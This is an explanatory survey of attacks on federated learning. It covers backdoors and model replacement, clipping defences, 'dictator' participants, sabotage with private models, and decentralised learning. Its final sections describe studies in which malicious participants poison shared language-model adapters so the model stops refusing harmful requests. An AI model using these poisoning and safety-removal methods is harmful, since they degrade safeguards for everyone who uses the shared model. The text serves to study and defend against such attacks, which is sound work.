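*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) tested this more directly by giving some of the honest participants correctly labelled examples of the trigger. In one task, the attacker wanted the model to classify photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and these honest participants received some of the photographs labelled "airplane". In all five tasks, the attack became weaker as the honest participants' share of the examples grew, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of them.

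### Clipping and the dispute over rare inputs

Model replacement depends on a very large update, so a simple defence is for the server to clip updates, shrinking any that exceeds a fixed length. In the one-parameter example, a limit of 1 would leave the honest updates at the settled value unchanged but cut the attacker's +32 to +1. The shared value would then move from 2 to 2.25 instead of 10.

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits from 3,383 people. The server picked 30 participants per round, and the attacker wanted the model to classify sevens written by certain people as ones. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, they let honest participants hold correctly labelled examples of these sevens. They tried attacker shares of 3.3% (one attacker in every round) and 0.33% (one attacker every ten rounds). Even without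 a defence, the attack became less effective once attackers made up less than 1% of participants.

Clipping updates to a length of 3 then stopped even the attacker that took part in every round. This had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, because in most rounds 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 5 wasn't enough by itself, though adding a little random noise helped. The attack was also harder when it targeted sevens from more people, because the model had more to learn and more honest participants had examples that corrected it.

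These limits don't carry over to other models, whose honest updates may be much longer or shorter. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the approach on other data. On Reddit comments, a limit of 10 left the accuracy of three backdoors at about 60% to 70%. On a collection of tweets, a limit of 15 left backdoor accuracy at about 43%. The server's operator would have to find a suitable limit for each model without knowing which backdoor to prevent.

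Wang and colleagues responded to Sun and colleagues with backdoors for inputs that honest participants rarely have. Besides the airline's planes, they used sevens from old Swedish church records and positive tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos, which the model was to classify as negative. The attacker planted the backdoor gradually and kept its updates within the server's limit. In the tests against defences, it took part once every ten rounds, and clipping didn't stop it. Even data poisoning worked despite clipping, although it had failed in the earlier experiments with less unusual triggers.

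The example with one parameter shows why the same defence can give different results. Suppose the server clips updates to a length of 1, and the fourth participant submits +1 in every round. With the first loss, the others pull back harder the further the value moves, so it never gets beyond about 2.67. With the second loss, they stop pulling back once the value passes 3, so it then rises by 0.25 per round and gets from 3 to 10 in 28 rounds. Clipping contains an attacker if honest participants have data that corrects the change. Otherwise it mainly slows the attacker down, which is still useful against a phone that takes part once but much less so against a hospital that takes part in every round.

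Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect backdoors that need only small updates. Researchers can fool most image models with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person might not notice. Wang and colleagues prove that if small alterations to a set of inputs fool a network, then a small change to the network's parameters makes it misclassify the same inputs unaltered, without affecting its output on ordinary data. The parameter change may have to grow with the square root of the number of targeted inputs, which again favours a narrow backdoor.

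However, the theorem requires a layer whose responses to all the examples, ordinary and targeted, are linearly independent, so the layer needs at least as many units as there are examples. That is demanding for a dataset of 50,000 photographs, although Wang and colleagues call their conditions mild. The experiments are therefore better evidence that clipping can fail than the theorem is.

### How many attackers are realistic?

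In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that attackers could control far fewer participants than most research on poisoning assumes. A common assumption is that the attacker controls 25% of participants. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so that would mean 250 million phones. The researchers consider at most 0.1% realistic for an attacker who only alters data on the phones, and at most 0.01% for one who alters the updates, because the second attacker has to break into each device.

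Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000, which would cost about $2.5 million to buy at the roughly $25 per device that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume. The attacker would also have to keep its software compatible with the app and avoid detection. Anyone who controlled that many phones could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware. Someone inside the company that makes the app might reach a far larger share of phones, but would probably also control the server and wouldn't need this attack.

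They tested whether attackers could lower the model's general accuracy, not plant a backdoor. In simulations with 1,000 to 34,000 participants, attackers who altered their updates did only limited damage when they made up 0.01% of participants, even under plain averaging. (The paper's figures for handwritten characters are inconsistent, with accuracy falling from 83.4% to 73.4% in the introduction but by about two percentage points in the results section.) When the server clipped updates, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, even when 1% of participants were attackers.

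Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute this robustness to random selection, which leaves most rounds without any attacker. Those honest rounds can repair the damage from general sabotage, but random selection protects less well against a backdoor that honest training doesn't remove, because the attacker then needs to be picked only once. The eight attackers among 80,000 Reddit users were 0.01% of the participants, the same share that Shejwalkar and colleagues accept as realistic, so their limit on attackers doesn't rule out model replacement. The stronger argument against the threat in large systems is that clipping takes little computation and the attacker would rarely be selected again.

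They found data poisoning completely ineffective in small groups of organisations. They consider altered updates unlikely there because the members are bound by contract and maintain their software professionally. This is reasonable for an outsider, who would have to break into a member such as a bank. The argument is weaker for a dishonest member, since one of five hospitals already makes up 20% of the group.

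In March 2026, Chen, Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about backdoors specifically in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They simulated 100 participants, 1% to 10% of them malicious, with the server picking 10 at random each round. Many earlier attacks assume that a fixed number of attackers takes part in every round. Chen and colleagues calculated that an attacker would have to control at least 71 of the 100 participants for a 99% chance of having four or more in a round. They also put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row at 0.001%.

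The second figure is correct only for one particular participant in five particular rounds. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 participants has at least one of them in a given round about 67% of the time, and in all of five given consecutive rounds about 13% of the time. Over the 500 to 2,000 rounds of these simulations, such a run of five is practically certain to occur. Even an attacker with a single participant would take part in about 50 of 500 rounds, and model replacement needs only one round.

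| Work | Participants | Picked per round | Share of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, images | 100 | 10 | One attacker in one round, or 1% and more throughout |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, Reddit | About 80,000 | 100 | 0.01% for 50% backdoor accuracy |
| Sun and colleagues | 3,383 | 30 | 0.33% and 3.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 200 to 80,000 | 10 to 100 | 0.5% to 5% |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | 1,000 to 34,000 | 25 to 50 | At most 0.01% realistic for altered updates |
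| Chen and colleagues | 100 | 10 | 1% to 10% |

The share that Chen and colleagues call practical is 100 to 1,000 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues accept for altered updates. How realistic a percentage is also depends on the system. One attacker among 100 participants is easy to imagine if the participants are companies, but in a system of a billion phones, an attacker would need to control ten million of them to reach the same 1%.

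Chen and colleagues also made their simulation more realistic by giving participants different data, making some slower than others, and having some lose their connection. They judged each backdoor by its average success over the last tenth of the training rounds and by how much that success fluctuated, instead of only by the final round. Under these conditions, several attacks that had looked almost perfect became unreliable. On Texas100, the hospital records used earlier to test membership inference, the rare-input attack by Wang and colleagues remained consistently effective, while three others did much worse. One of those three briefly worked well on the Purchase100 shopping data, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same time, which would make the attack hard to hide. On photographs, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still succeeded often.

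Model replacement did badly on both the hospital and the shopping data, but Chen and colleagues didn't let attackers scale up their updates, so they weren't testing the original attack. Without the scaling factor n/η, model replacement is little more than data poisoning. They ruled out scaling because it harmed ordinary accuracy in their own experiments, although Bagdasaryan and colleagues had seen no such harm, and because five of the nine industrial platforms in their survey don't offer secure aggregation, so a server could see a scaled update.

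The same survey also weakens this second argument, because Chen and colleagues list no protection against poisoning for seven of the nine platforms. A server that could see an abnormal update may have no procedure for rejecting it. The simulations used plain averaging with no defence, and some backdoors survived, so the result is a useful guide to how unreliable attacks are but not to how secure the platforms are.

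Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, also regard model replacement as less realistic than gradual poisoning over many rounds. They argue that replacing the model undetected usually requires high-privilege access to the system, and that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as training continues. Both points depend on the system. A participant can alter their own update by controlling only their own device, and detection depends on whether the server checks the update. The evidence on rare triggers shows that fading can take a long time.

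The papers conflict less than their titles suggest. One dishonest phone has very little chance of planting a backdoor in a keyboard model trained with clipping and thousands of participants per round. But if ten companies combine their updates by plain averaging, a dishonest member has a good chance of succeeding, and the studies of realistic settings don't show otherwise.

### Sunglasses and a blue cap

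Recent attacks have made the triggers more natural. Many earlier ones stamp a small coloured patch onto a digital image, so the attacker has to alter the image again when using the backdoor. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used objects that occur in real scenes as triggers. The backdoored model was meant to classify people wearing sunglasses in portraits as having black hair, and a stop sign with a small blue cap above it as a different sign, such as one that gives priority. They used an image-editing model to add the sunglasses and caps to ordinary photographs for the attackers' training data.

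Each malicious participant trained on pairs of pictures that differed only in the trigger, the sunglasses. The training objective pushed the model's internal features for the two pictures apart, so that the model learned to react to the sunglasses and not to the face or the background. The objective also kept the parameters close to those of the shared model. In the property-inference attack, a participant similarly taught the model to separate people with and without glasses, but here the attacker uses the separation to change the model's output.

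Two of the eight participants were malicious, and all eight took part in every round. Under plain averaging, the new method's stop-sign backdoor succeeded every time, compared with 96.6% of the time for simpler backdoor training. On portraits, with one of the two networks tested, the new method succeeded 81.3% of the time and the simpler one 77.2%, but both rates varied by several points, so the difference may be due to chance. Accuracy on untouched images stayed close to that of training without attackers. The new method adds little when the server only averages, but it helps more when the server filters out unusual updates. Under one such rule, it raised success on portraits from 52.1% to 84.5%.

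The attackers didn't need to scale up their updates because they contributed a quarter of every average. Attackers on phones would have a far smaller share, but two cooperating companies in a small group could have one that large. All the tests used digitally edited pictures. Herath and colleagues designed the blue cap so that someone could attach it to a real sign, but a photograph of a real cap in rain or at dusk might look different enough from the edited pictures for the backdoor to fail.

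### What the other participants receive

Honest participants end up using a model that contains the backdoor. When the trigger is a natural feature, the attacker doesn't have to touch their devices or data again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of cars that jointly learn to recognise road signs, where an attacker could plant a backdoor that makes a certain advertisement look like a stop sign. Every car that uses the model would then misread the advertisement wherever it appears. Without the backdoor, the attacker would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards to get the same effect.

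The harm from a backdoored word predictor is less obvious. The user types the beginning of an ordinary sentence, and the keyboard suggests a particular restaurant or brand. The user has no reason to suspect that another participant chose the word. The attacker profits if some of the millions who see the suggestion follow it.

Whether a backdoor reaches users depends partly on timing. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that in production systems, the model a device uses for predictions is separate from the one it is training. A backdoor that fades after 20 rounds may therefore be gone before the provider releases the next version, while one that lasts thousands of rounds will probably still be there. Providers often keep training a model after its release, so an attacker who misses one version may get another chance.

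A backdoor for rare inputs leaves most users unaffected but can make the model fail every time for the same small group, such as people with an uncommon style of handwriting or from a particular ethnic group. Wang and colleagues consider this the main danger of their attack. Because the group is small, few participants have data that would correct the backdoor, so it persists.

Testing the model's accuracy won't usually reveal a backdoor, since the model does well on everything except the trigger. Wang and colleagues proved that checking a network for any difference from the correct behaviour is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. A participant might still find a particular backdoor, but would need some idea of what to look for. It also can't count on removing a backdoor by training its copy further on its own data. If those data contain no green cars, for example,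 the training does little to stop the model from classifying green cars as birds.

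## Participants who override the others or keep the better model for themselves

A backdoor leaves the shared model useful to the other participants. A participant that competes with them may want to deny them a useful model, either by making the shared model fit only its own data or by keeping a better model than the one they receive. Several participants may try this at once, and the outcome then depends on whether their aims conflict.

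### Erasing everyone else's contribution

*Power to the Clients* (Alipour and Amiri, 2025) describes a "dictator client", which erases the other participants' contributions from the shared model and preserves its own. The model then develops almost as if the others had never taken part. The dictator needs only the broadcasts to do this and doesn't see anyone else's data or individual updates.

It saves the first broadcast and trains this private copy alone, on its own data. Each later broadcast contains the others' combined update, which the dictator isolates by subtracting its own part. In the next round, it submits its own next step together with the exact reverse of what the others contributed. If P(t) is the private copy and G(t) the shared model in round t, the result is

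G(t+1) = P(t+1) + the others' combined change in round t

The dictator's submission moves the shared model to P(t+1), and only the others' latest change is added to it. This amounts to repeating model replacement in every round, with the dictator's solo model as the replacement. The dictator has to know the server's learning rate to scale its submission. If it doesn't, it can work out the rate by submitting one very large update and measuring how far the model moves.

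The formula is exact, but it doesn't prove that the shared model converges to the dictator's. The dictator cancels the others' updates one round late, so their latest change always remains in the shared model. Alipour and Amiri call this remainder negligible because it comes from a single round, but its size depends on the size of the training steps. In normal training, the others' updates shrink as the model learns their data. Under a dictator, the model never learns their data, so their updates stay large. In the earlier example with the private numbers 1, 2, 3 and 2, suppose the holder of 3 becomes the dictator. Its private copy settles at 3. The shared value would have settled at 2 under honest training, but now settles at about 2.64 because the others pull it down again in every round. With steps a tenth as long, it would settle at about 2.95.

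In the main experiments, five participants took part in every round, and each held two of the ten classes. With honest training on MNIST, the shared model's accuracy ranged from 66% to 96%, depending on whose digits it was tested on. A dictator raised accuracy on its own digits to between 94% and almost 100% and reduced accuracy on everyone else's to exactly 0%. On CIFAR-10, dictators reached 65% to 77% on their own classes, and accuracy on the other participants' classes was again 0%.

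A model trained only on 0s and 1s learns never to answer "2", so it gets every 2 wrong, which explains the zero accuracies. If all participants held similar data, the dictator's solo model would work fairly well for the others too, and they would lose only the benefit of training together.

The dictator also ends up with a model that it could have trained on its own data, so taking over the shared model makes sense only if the dictator benefits from the others using that model. Alipour and Amiri mention recommendation systems that favour a few users' tastes, and schemes that reward participants according to their influence on the model. A medical model fitted to one hospital's patients could be unsafe for another hospital's patients.

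A dictator has to submit an unusually large update to cancel all the others, so clipping stopped a lone dictator. Clipping was less effective against two dictators among the five participants. On MNIST, it reduced accuracy on the dictators' own digits from about 88% to 65% and 51%, but the three honest participants' accuracy was still only 0%, 0.4% and 11%.

### Allies, traitors and rivals

Cooperating dictators exchange their gradients and train one private copy of the model together. Each then cancels an equal share of the honest participants' contributions. On MNIST, two allies each reached about 88% accuracy on their own digits, and three reached between 80% and 94%, while the honest participants reached 0%.

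An ally can betray its partner by secretly training a second copy of the model on its own data alone. It keeps a running total of the difference between the two copies and submits that total when it chooses. In the test, one of two allies did this in round 10, and the shared model abruptly failed on the other's data. Alipour and Amiri don't examine how the partner might respond. If the partner carried on as before, its next submission would pull the model about halfway back to the joint copy, so a traitor would do best to wait until the last round.

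If all participants act as dictators independently, training collapses. With five of them, the shared model includes each contribution once and the four others each subtract it, leaving it with a net weight of minus three. In the experiment, the loss rose rapidly on everyone's data. The same arithmetic suggests that two dictators are enough to make training unstable. In the example with four numbers, suppose the holders of 1 and 3 are both dictators and their private copies have settled. A shared value of 2.4 then moves to 1.5, 2.6 and 1.2, swinging more widely each time.

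### Sabotage with a private model on the side

Most attackers who wreck a shared model also lose the use of it. Zhang and Ye (2025), in *FedThief*, designed an attack that avoids this. Each attacker keeps three models:

- A private model learns from the attacker's real data. The attackers work together and pool the gradients for this model.
- A copy of the shared model follows the broadcasts, and the attacker uses it to compute the harmful updates.
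- An error model applies only the harmful updates, so that its mistakes show what they do.

The attacker holds back a fifth of its data to learn how much weight to give each model's predictions. It then trains the private model to match the predictions of the weighted combination and uses the combination as its final model.

Zhang and Ye divided each dataset evenly among 50 participants, of whom 10 or 20 were attackers. These are the accuracies under plain averaging, with harmful updates from an existing attack called Min-Sum:

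| Dataset | Everyone honest | 10 attackers: shared model | 10 attackers: their own model | 20 attackers: shared model | 20 attackers: their own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.60% | 98.43% | 98.57% | 97.96% | 98.42% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.67% | 84.77% | 84.92% | 84.01% | 84.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.28% | 54.90% | 57.55% | 38.84% | 55.99% |

The attackers nearly always had a better model than their victims, but on the two easy datasets the difference was mostly too small to matter. Their model was also usually worse than the one honest training would have given them. Zhang and Ye tested 108 combinations of dataset, attack, averaging rule and number of attackers, and the attackers beat the honest result in only two, by less than 0.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the 20 attackers lost about 5 percentage points, while the others lost 22. Such a loss would hurt a hospital that wants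 the best possible diagnosis, but a lender that wants to judge risks better than its competitors could still benefit.

The attackers still benefited from the others' work. In the run with 20 attackers, they reached 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only the private model and 56% when they added the other two models. When Zhang and Ye averaged the results over all the rules for combining updates, honest participants often did worse than if they had trained alone, so they would have good reason to leave once they noticed. The experiments don't show whether a single attacker could do the same, since even the smaller group of attackers could draw on a fifth of all the data.

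### Paying competitors to be honest

Two years earlier, Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, had analysed this conflict of interest as a game. In its simplest form, each participant estimates an unknown average from its own data and sends the estimate to a server, which returns the mean of all the estimates. A participant's reward is

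average squared error of the others − λ × its own squared error

λ is how much a participant cares about its own accuracy compared with its rivals' failure. If both are measured in accuracy points instead of squared errors, the CIFAR-10 attack by 20 participants is worthwhile for any participant whose λ is below about 4.

Suppose there are four companies, and one of them randomly adds or subtracts 4 from its estimate before sending it. The mean moves up or down by 1. The company knows which, corrects the result for itself and loses nothing, but the others' expected squared error rises by 1. A larger distortion would do more damage at no extra cost. The others could rely less on the mean, but as long as the distortion is finite, the mean still contains some information and they do best to give it some weight. Dorner and colleagues proved that the game therefore has no equilibrium in which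 all distortions stay finite. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies that nobody can improve on alone.)

The outcome is milder if participants avoid distortions above a certain size, perhaps because extreme values would look suspicious. Everyone then distorts up to the limit, but working together still helps. With ten participants and random distortions as large as the typical error of an honest estimate, each participant's expected squared error is 18% of what it would be if they worked alone, compared with 10% if everyone were honest.

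To restore honesty, the server charges each participant C times the squared distance between its message and the mean, and divides the money among the others. In the example, adding or subtracting 4 puts the company's message 3 further from the mean and moves the mean 1 away from everyone else's. On average, the company pays 9C more and gets C back, a net cost of 8C for a gain of 1. Honesty is therefore its best choice if C is greater than 1/8. For N participants, the condition is

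C > 1 / ((N − 1)² − 1)

With four participants, λ has to be above 4/9. With ten, 1/80 is enough. With two, no payment works, because both messages are always equally far from the mean and the charges cancel. Honest participants pay nothing on average, so joining remains worthwhile for a company that cares enough about its own accuracy.

The result depends on the assumptions that participants value money and accuracy on the same scale, draw their data from a common source, act alone and expect the others to be honest. A large enough group of participants working together could shift the mean towards its own messages and reduce its payments.

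Dorner and colleagues also propose a version without money, in which the server adds noise to the answer it returns to a participant whose message is far from the mean. Their original theorem about this version was wrong because a participant that ignores the server's answer isn't affected by the noise, so it can distort its messages without limit. They found the error while using a language model to translate their proofs into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The corrected theorem applies only to participants that put at least some weight on the answer.

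Dorner and colleagues proved that, in training over many rounds, large enough payments make the distortions arbitrarily small. The proof requires a loss that curves upwards in every direction, and covers only random noise whose strength participants choose in advance, so it doesn't apply to dictators or backdoors. A dictator would probably have to pay a lot, because its submissions lie far from the mean. An attacker who plants a backdoor gradually would pay little, and might earn more than that from the backdoor.

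They also tested the payments on neural networks, which don't meet the theorem's conditions. On handwritten characters from 3,597 people, a third of the writers added noise to their updates, and strong noise raised the final loss by 0.042. Payments with C = 0.00005 made that noise unprofitable. Even with C four times as large, 90% of writers paid less than 0.006 over the whole of training when everyone was honest. On tweets, noise did more damage, so the payments had to be larger, and 90% of honest users paid less than 0.034.

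The remaining honest participants can pay much more if their data are unusual. A hospital with patients unlike everyone else's would send updates far from the mean in every round and might leave, although its data would improve the model most. Dorner and colleagues therefore recommend the scheme for firms with similar data and advise against using it for individuals.

*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) addresses a different temptation, to let others supply the costly data. Its scheme reimburses each participant for the cost of the samples they contribute, so nobody has a reason to hold data back. But the scheme isn't designed to prevent sabotage, because participants in the paper's model don't gain from a rival's errors.

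### Several backdoors in one model

Competitors may each want to plant their own backdoor. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, give the example of companies that jointly train a recommendation model and could each try to promote their own products. The researchers simulated up to eight attackers who didn't coordinate. Each used a differently shaped patch in the same corner of the image and tried to make the model predict a different wrong class.

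When eight attackers took part in every round without scaling up their updates, the backdoors mostly coexisted. They worked 85% of the time on average on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 77% on CIFAR-10, and ordinary accuracy was within three points of its level with one attacker. Clipping made almost no difference. Unlike rival dictators, these attackers want the model to give different outputs on different inputs, so one can succeed without undoing another's work. However, the server picked only 10 of the 100 participants per round, so the attackers made up eight of the ten.

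On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs with 200 classes, the backdoors interfered with each other. A single attacker succeeded 94% of the time. The average success rate was 88% with two attackers, 32% with three, and practically zero with eight. Ordinary accuracy fell from 52% to 38%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the model was too small, or that there were too many classes, for it to learn everything at once.

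They also had the eight attackers use model replacement once each, ten rounds apart. Each backdoor worked almost perfectly at first and had nearly vanished by the next attacker's turn. At the end, the average success rate was 3% on MNIST and 1% on CIFAR-10. A lone attacker's backdoor on CIFAR-10 also faded but then recovered to almost 70% within 100 rounds, so the later attackers probably helped erase the earlier backdoors. On Tiny-ImageNet, the last backdoor still worked 99% of the time, but that attacker had reduced the model's ordinary accuracy to 0.5%, no better than guessing.

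### Averaging with neighbours instead of a server

All these attackers act through an average computed by a server. In peer-to-peer, or decentralised, learning, each participant keeps its own model, exchanges it with a few neighbours after every training step, and averages it with theirs. Supporters argue that this protects privacy because no central party controls the process. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) conclude in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* that decentralised learning gives ordinary participants more power over one another.

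If each participant averages its model with those of four neighbours, each neighbour contributes a fifth of the new model, compared with a thousandth for each phone in federated learning with 1,000 phones per round. However, a participant's influence weakens with distance. In a chain of five participants, the first one's neighbour contributes half of its new model, but an update from the far end reaches it at only 1/54 of its original strength.

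These shares assume that the attacker sends an ordinary model. If it knows all the models that its victim is about to average, it can choose the result. Suppose the victim's value is 2, its other neighbour's is 5, and the attacker wants the average to be 10. It sends 3 × 10 − 2 − 5 = 23, which makes the average of the three values 10. A dictator in federated learning can never cancel the others' latest change, but this attacker can, because it sees the current models before it sends its own. If everyone has to send at the same time, it can use the models from the previous round and do nearly as well.

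Overriding the model also exposes the victim's data. The victim trains from parameters the attacker chose and sends back the result. The attacker subtracts those parameters from the result to get this participant's individual gradient, rather than just a sum across participants. With parameters designed to make gradient inversion easy, Pasquini and colleagues recovered recognisable photographs from a batch of 64. Such recovery had previously required a malicious server.

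The attacker needs a connection to every one of the victim's neighbours. In a large grid where everyone has four neighbours, no two neighbours of the same participant are connected, so the attacker would have to add links. Many peer-to-peer systems allow this, because participants choose their own neighbours. With fewer connections, an attacker can still send the victim's own update back to the victim. This causes the victim's model to overfit its own data, which makes membership inference easier.

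The usual defences work less well without a server. Secure aggregation would hide the neighbours' individual models, but an attacker with two accounts can connect both to the same neighbours, connect only one to the victim, and subtract one sum from the other to recover the victim's model. A participant can limit its neighbours' influence by clipping their models towards its own, but its model then reveals more about its data. Connecting everyone to everyone reduces each participant's influence to the level of federated learning, but each must then exchange models with all the others and, without secure aggregation, can see each of their updates.

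Payments are also harder to organise without a server. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) points out that earlier methods for rewarding truthful updates all rely on a server to collect information from everyone, and proposes one that does not. Dorner and colleagues suggest that their payments could work without a server if participants sent their messages publicly and committed to paying. But public messages would reveal each participant's updates to all the others.

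Other researchers dispute how general Pasquini and colleagues' findings are. *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) objects that they depend on strong assumptions about the attacker's position and on a way of averaging that spreads information poorly. *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2024) argues that they concern protocols based on averaging, and that another family of peer-to-peer protocols may protect privacy better than a server does. *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* (2024) found that networks without a server generally protected privacy better, especially when no fully trusted server was available. However, *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (2024) showed that participants who only observe can reconstruct others' data, and that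 trusting one's immediate neighbours isn't enough to prevent this.

The two sides disagree largely because they compare different things. Removing the server eliminates the most powerful position in the system, which is a gain if nobody trusts whoever would occupy it. It also leaves the participants with at least as much power as before, and usually more. Five hospitals that already trust their server would gain little by removing it. If they all exchanged models directly, each would still contribute a fifth of every average, but it could also see every other hospital's update separately and send each of them a different model.

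## Federated fine-tuning of language models

Organisations that adapt a language model together usually start from an existing one, such as Meta's Llama. Exchanging all its billions of parameters in every round would be slow and expensive, so they freeze these parameters, train a small set of additional ones, and send only the small set to the server. *A Survey on Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the large savings in computing and communication. In most tests, a few participants could still change how the shared model answers everyone, even though more than 99% of its parameters are frozen.

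### Adapters and what the server averages

The usual addition is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Each layer of the model multiplies its input by large matrices. To adapt one of these matrices, W, LoRA leaves it unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. In an adapter of rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many.

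Every participant holds the same frozen model, and the server averages and broadcasts only the adapters. In many systems it averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately, although only their product changes the model. Suppose A and B are single numbers, and one participant has A = B = 1 while another has A = B = −1. Both adapters add 1 to the weight W, but the averages of A and B are both 0, so the shared adapter adds nothing. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu et al., 2026) shows that this separation also creates a security gap, because a server that checks A and B individually can accept a pair whose product is harmful.

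Freezing most of the model doesn't reduce anyone's share of the average, and the adapter affects every answer the model gives. A small adapter does limit which changes are possible, so the question is how large a change an attacker needs. (It also limits leakage. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) recovers text from adapter updates, but less of it when the adapters are smaller.)

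### Training the shared model to answer harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when some participants train on such requests paired with answers that comply. A participant could train a private copy of the model to stop refusing, but this attack also gives the other organisations and their users a model without refusals.

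Three of the ten participants were malicious, and the server picked three of the ten at random in each of 100 rounds. The honest participants trained on real chatbot conversations from one of two collections, LMSYS-Chat and WildChat. The attackers used either unsafe examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, or examples that another language model had written for them. All of them trained an adapter for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that an automatic judge considered safe:

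| Honest data | Harmful data | No attackers | Three attackers | Best of six filters | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 66% | 26% | 28% | 84% |
| LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 66% | 11% | 17% | 83% |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 43% | 12% | 14% | 82% |
| WildChat | Generated | 43% | 6% | 10% | 73% |

The largest fall is 55 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives 70%, which doesn't match its tables. This version of Llama 2 had no safety training, so the attackers mostly kept it from learning to refuse, and it wasn't very safe without them either. Its helpfulness score on ordinary questions barely changed with LMSYS-Chat and fell slightly with WildChat, so a group that tested only for usefulness would probably not notice.

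The filters discarded unusual updates or gave them less weight. On a cruder measure, which searches the answers for typical refusal phrases, one filter gained 15 points, but none came close to restoring the original level. Many such filters need an honest majority. Each round used three participants picked at random, and most of them were honest in about 82% of rounds, so a lack of honest updates can explain only part of the failure. Ye and colleagues suggest that the filters also failed because honest and malicious updates look alike. Honest participants train the model to answer ordinary requests directly and in detail, and attackers train it to answer harmful requests in the same way. In one test, a filter gave two honest participants no weight.

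The attack worked equally well in larger groups with the same share of attackers. With 100 participants, 30 of them malicious, safe answers fell from 55% to 9%.

To repair the finished adapter, the server trains it for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers. The server doesn't need to know who attacked. The table shows the best version, in which a separate language model writes the examples. With examples from existing datasets, the share of safe answers reached only 13% to 44%. The repair happens after the last round, so it doesn't protect a participant who is already using an adapter the server sent out earlier.

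### One attacker among fifteen

In *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024) started from four chat models that complied with fewer than 4% of harmful requests. Fifteen participants, of whom zero, one or five were attackers, then trained the models on medical or mathematical questions. Compliance rose substantially with either one or five attackers, and with LoRA it exceeded 70% by round 20 in most cases. The single-attacker results are the most direct evidence that one participant can weaken the refusals of everyone's model, though they appear only as curves, without stated percentages. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals when nobody attacks, so such a decline doesn't prove that a group has an attacker.

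The same tests included two alternatives to LoRA that train only scaling factors inside the model, so participants share about 60 to 400 times fewer parameters. With these methods, compliance with harmful requests typically reached 40% to 60%, which is lower than with LoRA but still far above the starting level of under 4%. The methods were also unreliable for teaching the medical task and sometimes made the model worse at it, whereas LoRA always improved it. Sharing fewer parameters therefore reduced the attackers' influence partly by reducing what any participant could teach the model.

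*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports a similar effect for backdoors from a malicious server, which were noticeably harder to plant with adapters of rank 512 than with rank 1,024 or full training. Removing refusals probably takes a smaller change than teaching the model something new, because the model can already write the harmful answer and the attacker only has to change whether it does.

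The damage also persisted after the attackers left. In another test by Li and colleagues, three attackers took part only in the first few rounds, during which compliance with harmful requests rose to as much as 65%. It stayed roughly level while nine honest participants continued to train on medical questions. Those questions contain no harmful requests, so they did not train the model to refuse again, just as honest data without the trigger leaves a backdoor in place. Three new participants with safety examples then reduced compliance to below 10% within a few rounds, but one model lost up to 3 percentage points of accuracy on medical questions and 20 on mathematics.

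Li and colleagues also found that filters can work if the honest participants have similar data. They tested two of the more advanced filters, DnC and ClippedClustering, with three attackers among 15 participants. These are the shares of harmful requests that the model complied with:

| Honest participants' data | Plain averaging | DnC | ClippedClustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
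| Mathematical questions | 49.5% | 85.5% | 3.0% |
| Half the participants have each | 77.5% | 82.5% | 81.0% |

When honest participants work on two different subjects, their updates already differ, so harmful updates no longer stand out. This case is the most relevant for organisations, which usually collaborate because their data differ.

### Newer models and better detectors

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, January 2026) repeated the attack by Ye and colleagues on two newer models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. With one combination of datasets, the share of safe answers from Llama 3.1 fell from 76% to 21% when two of the ten participants were attackers, and to 15% when three were. Seven older filters again failed. With three attackers, even the best of them resulted in only 21% safe answers.

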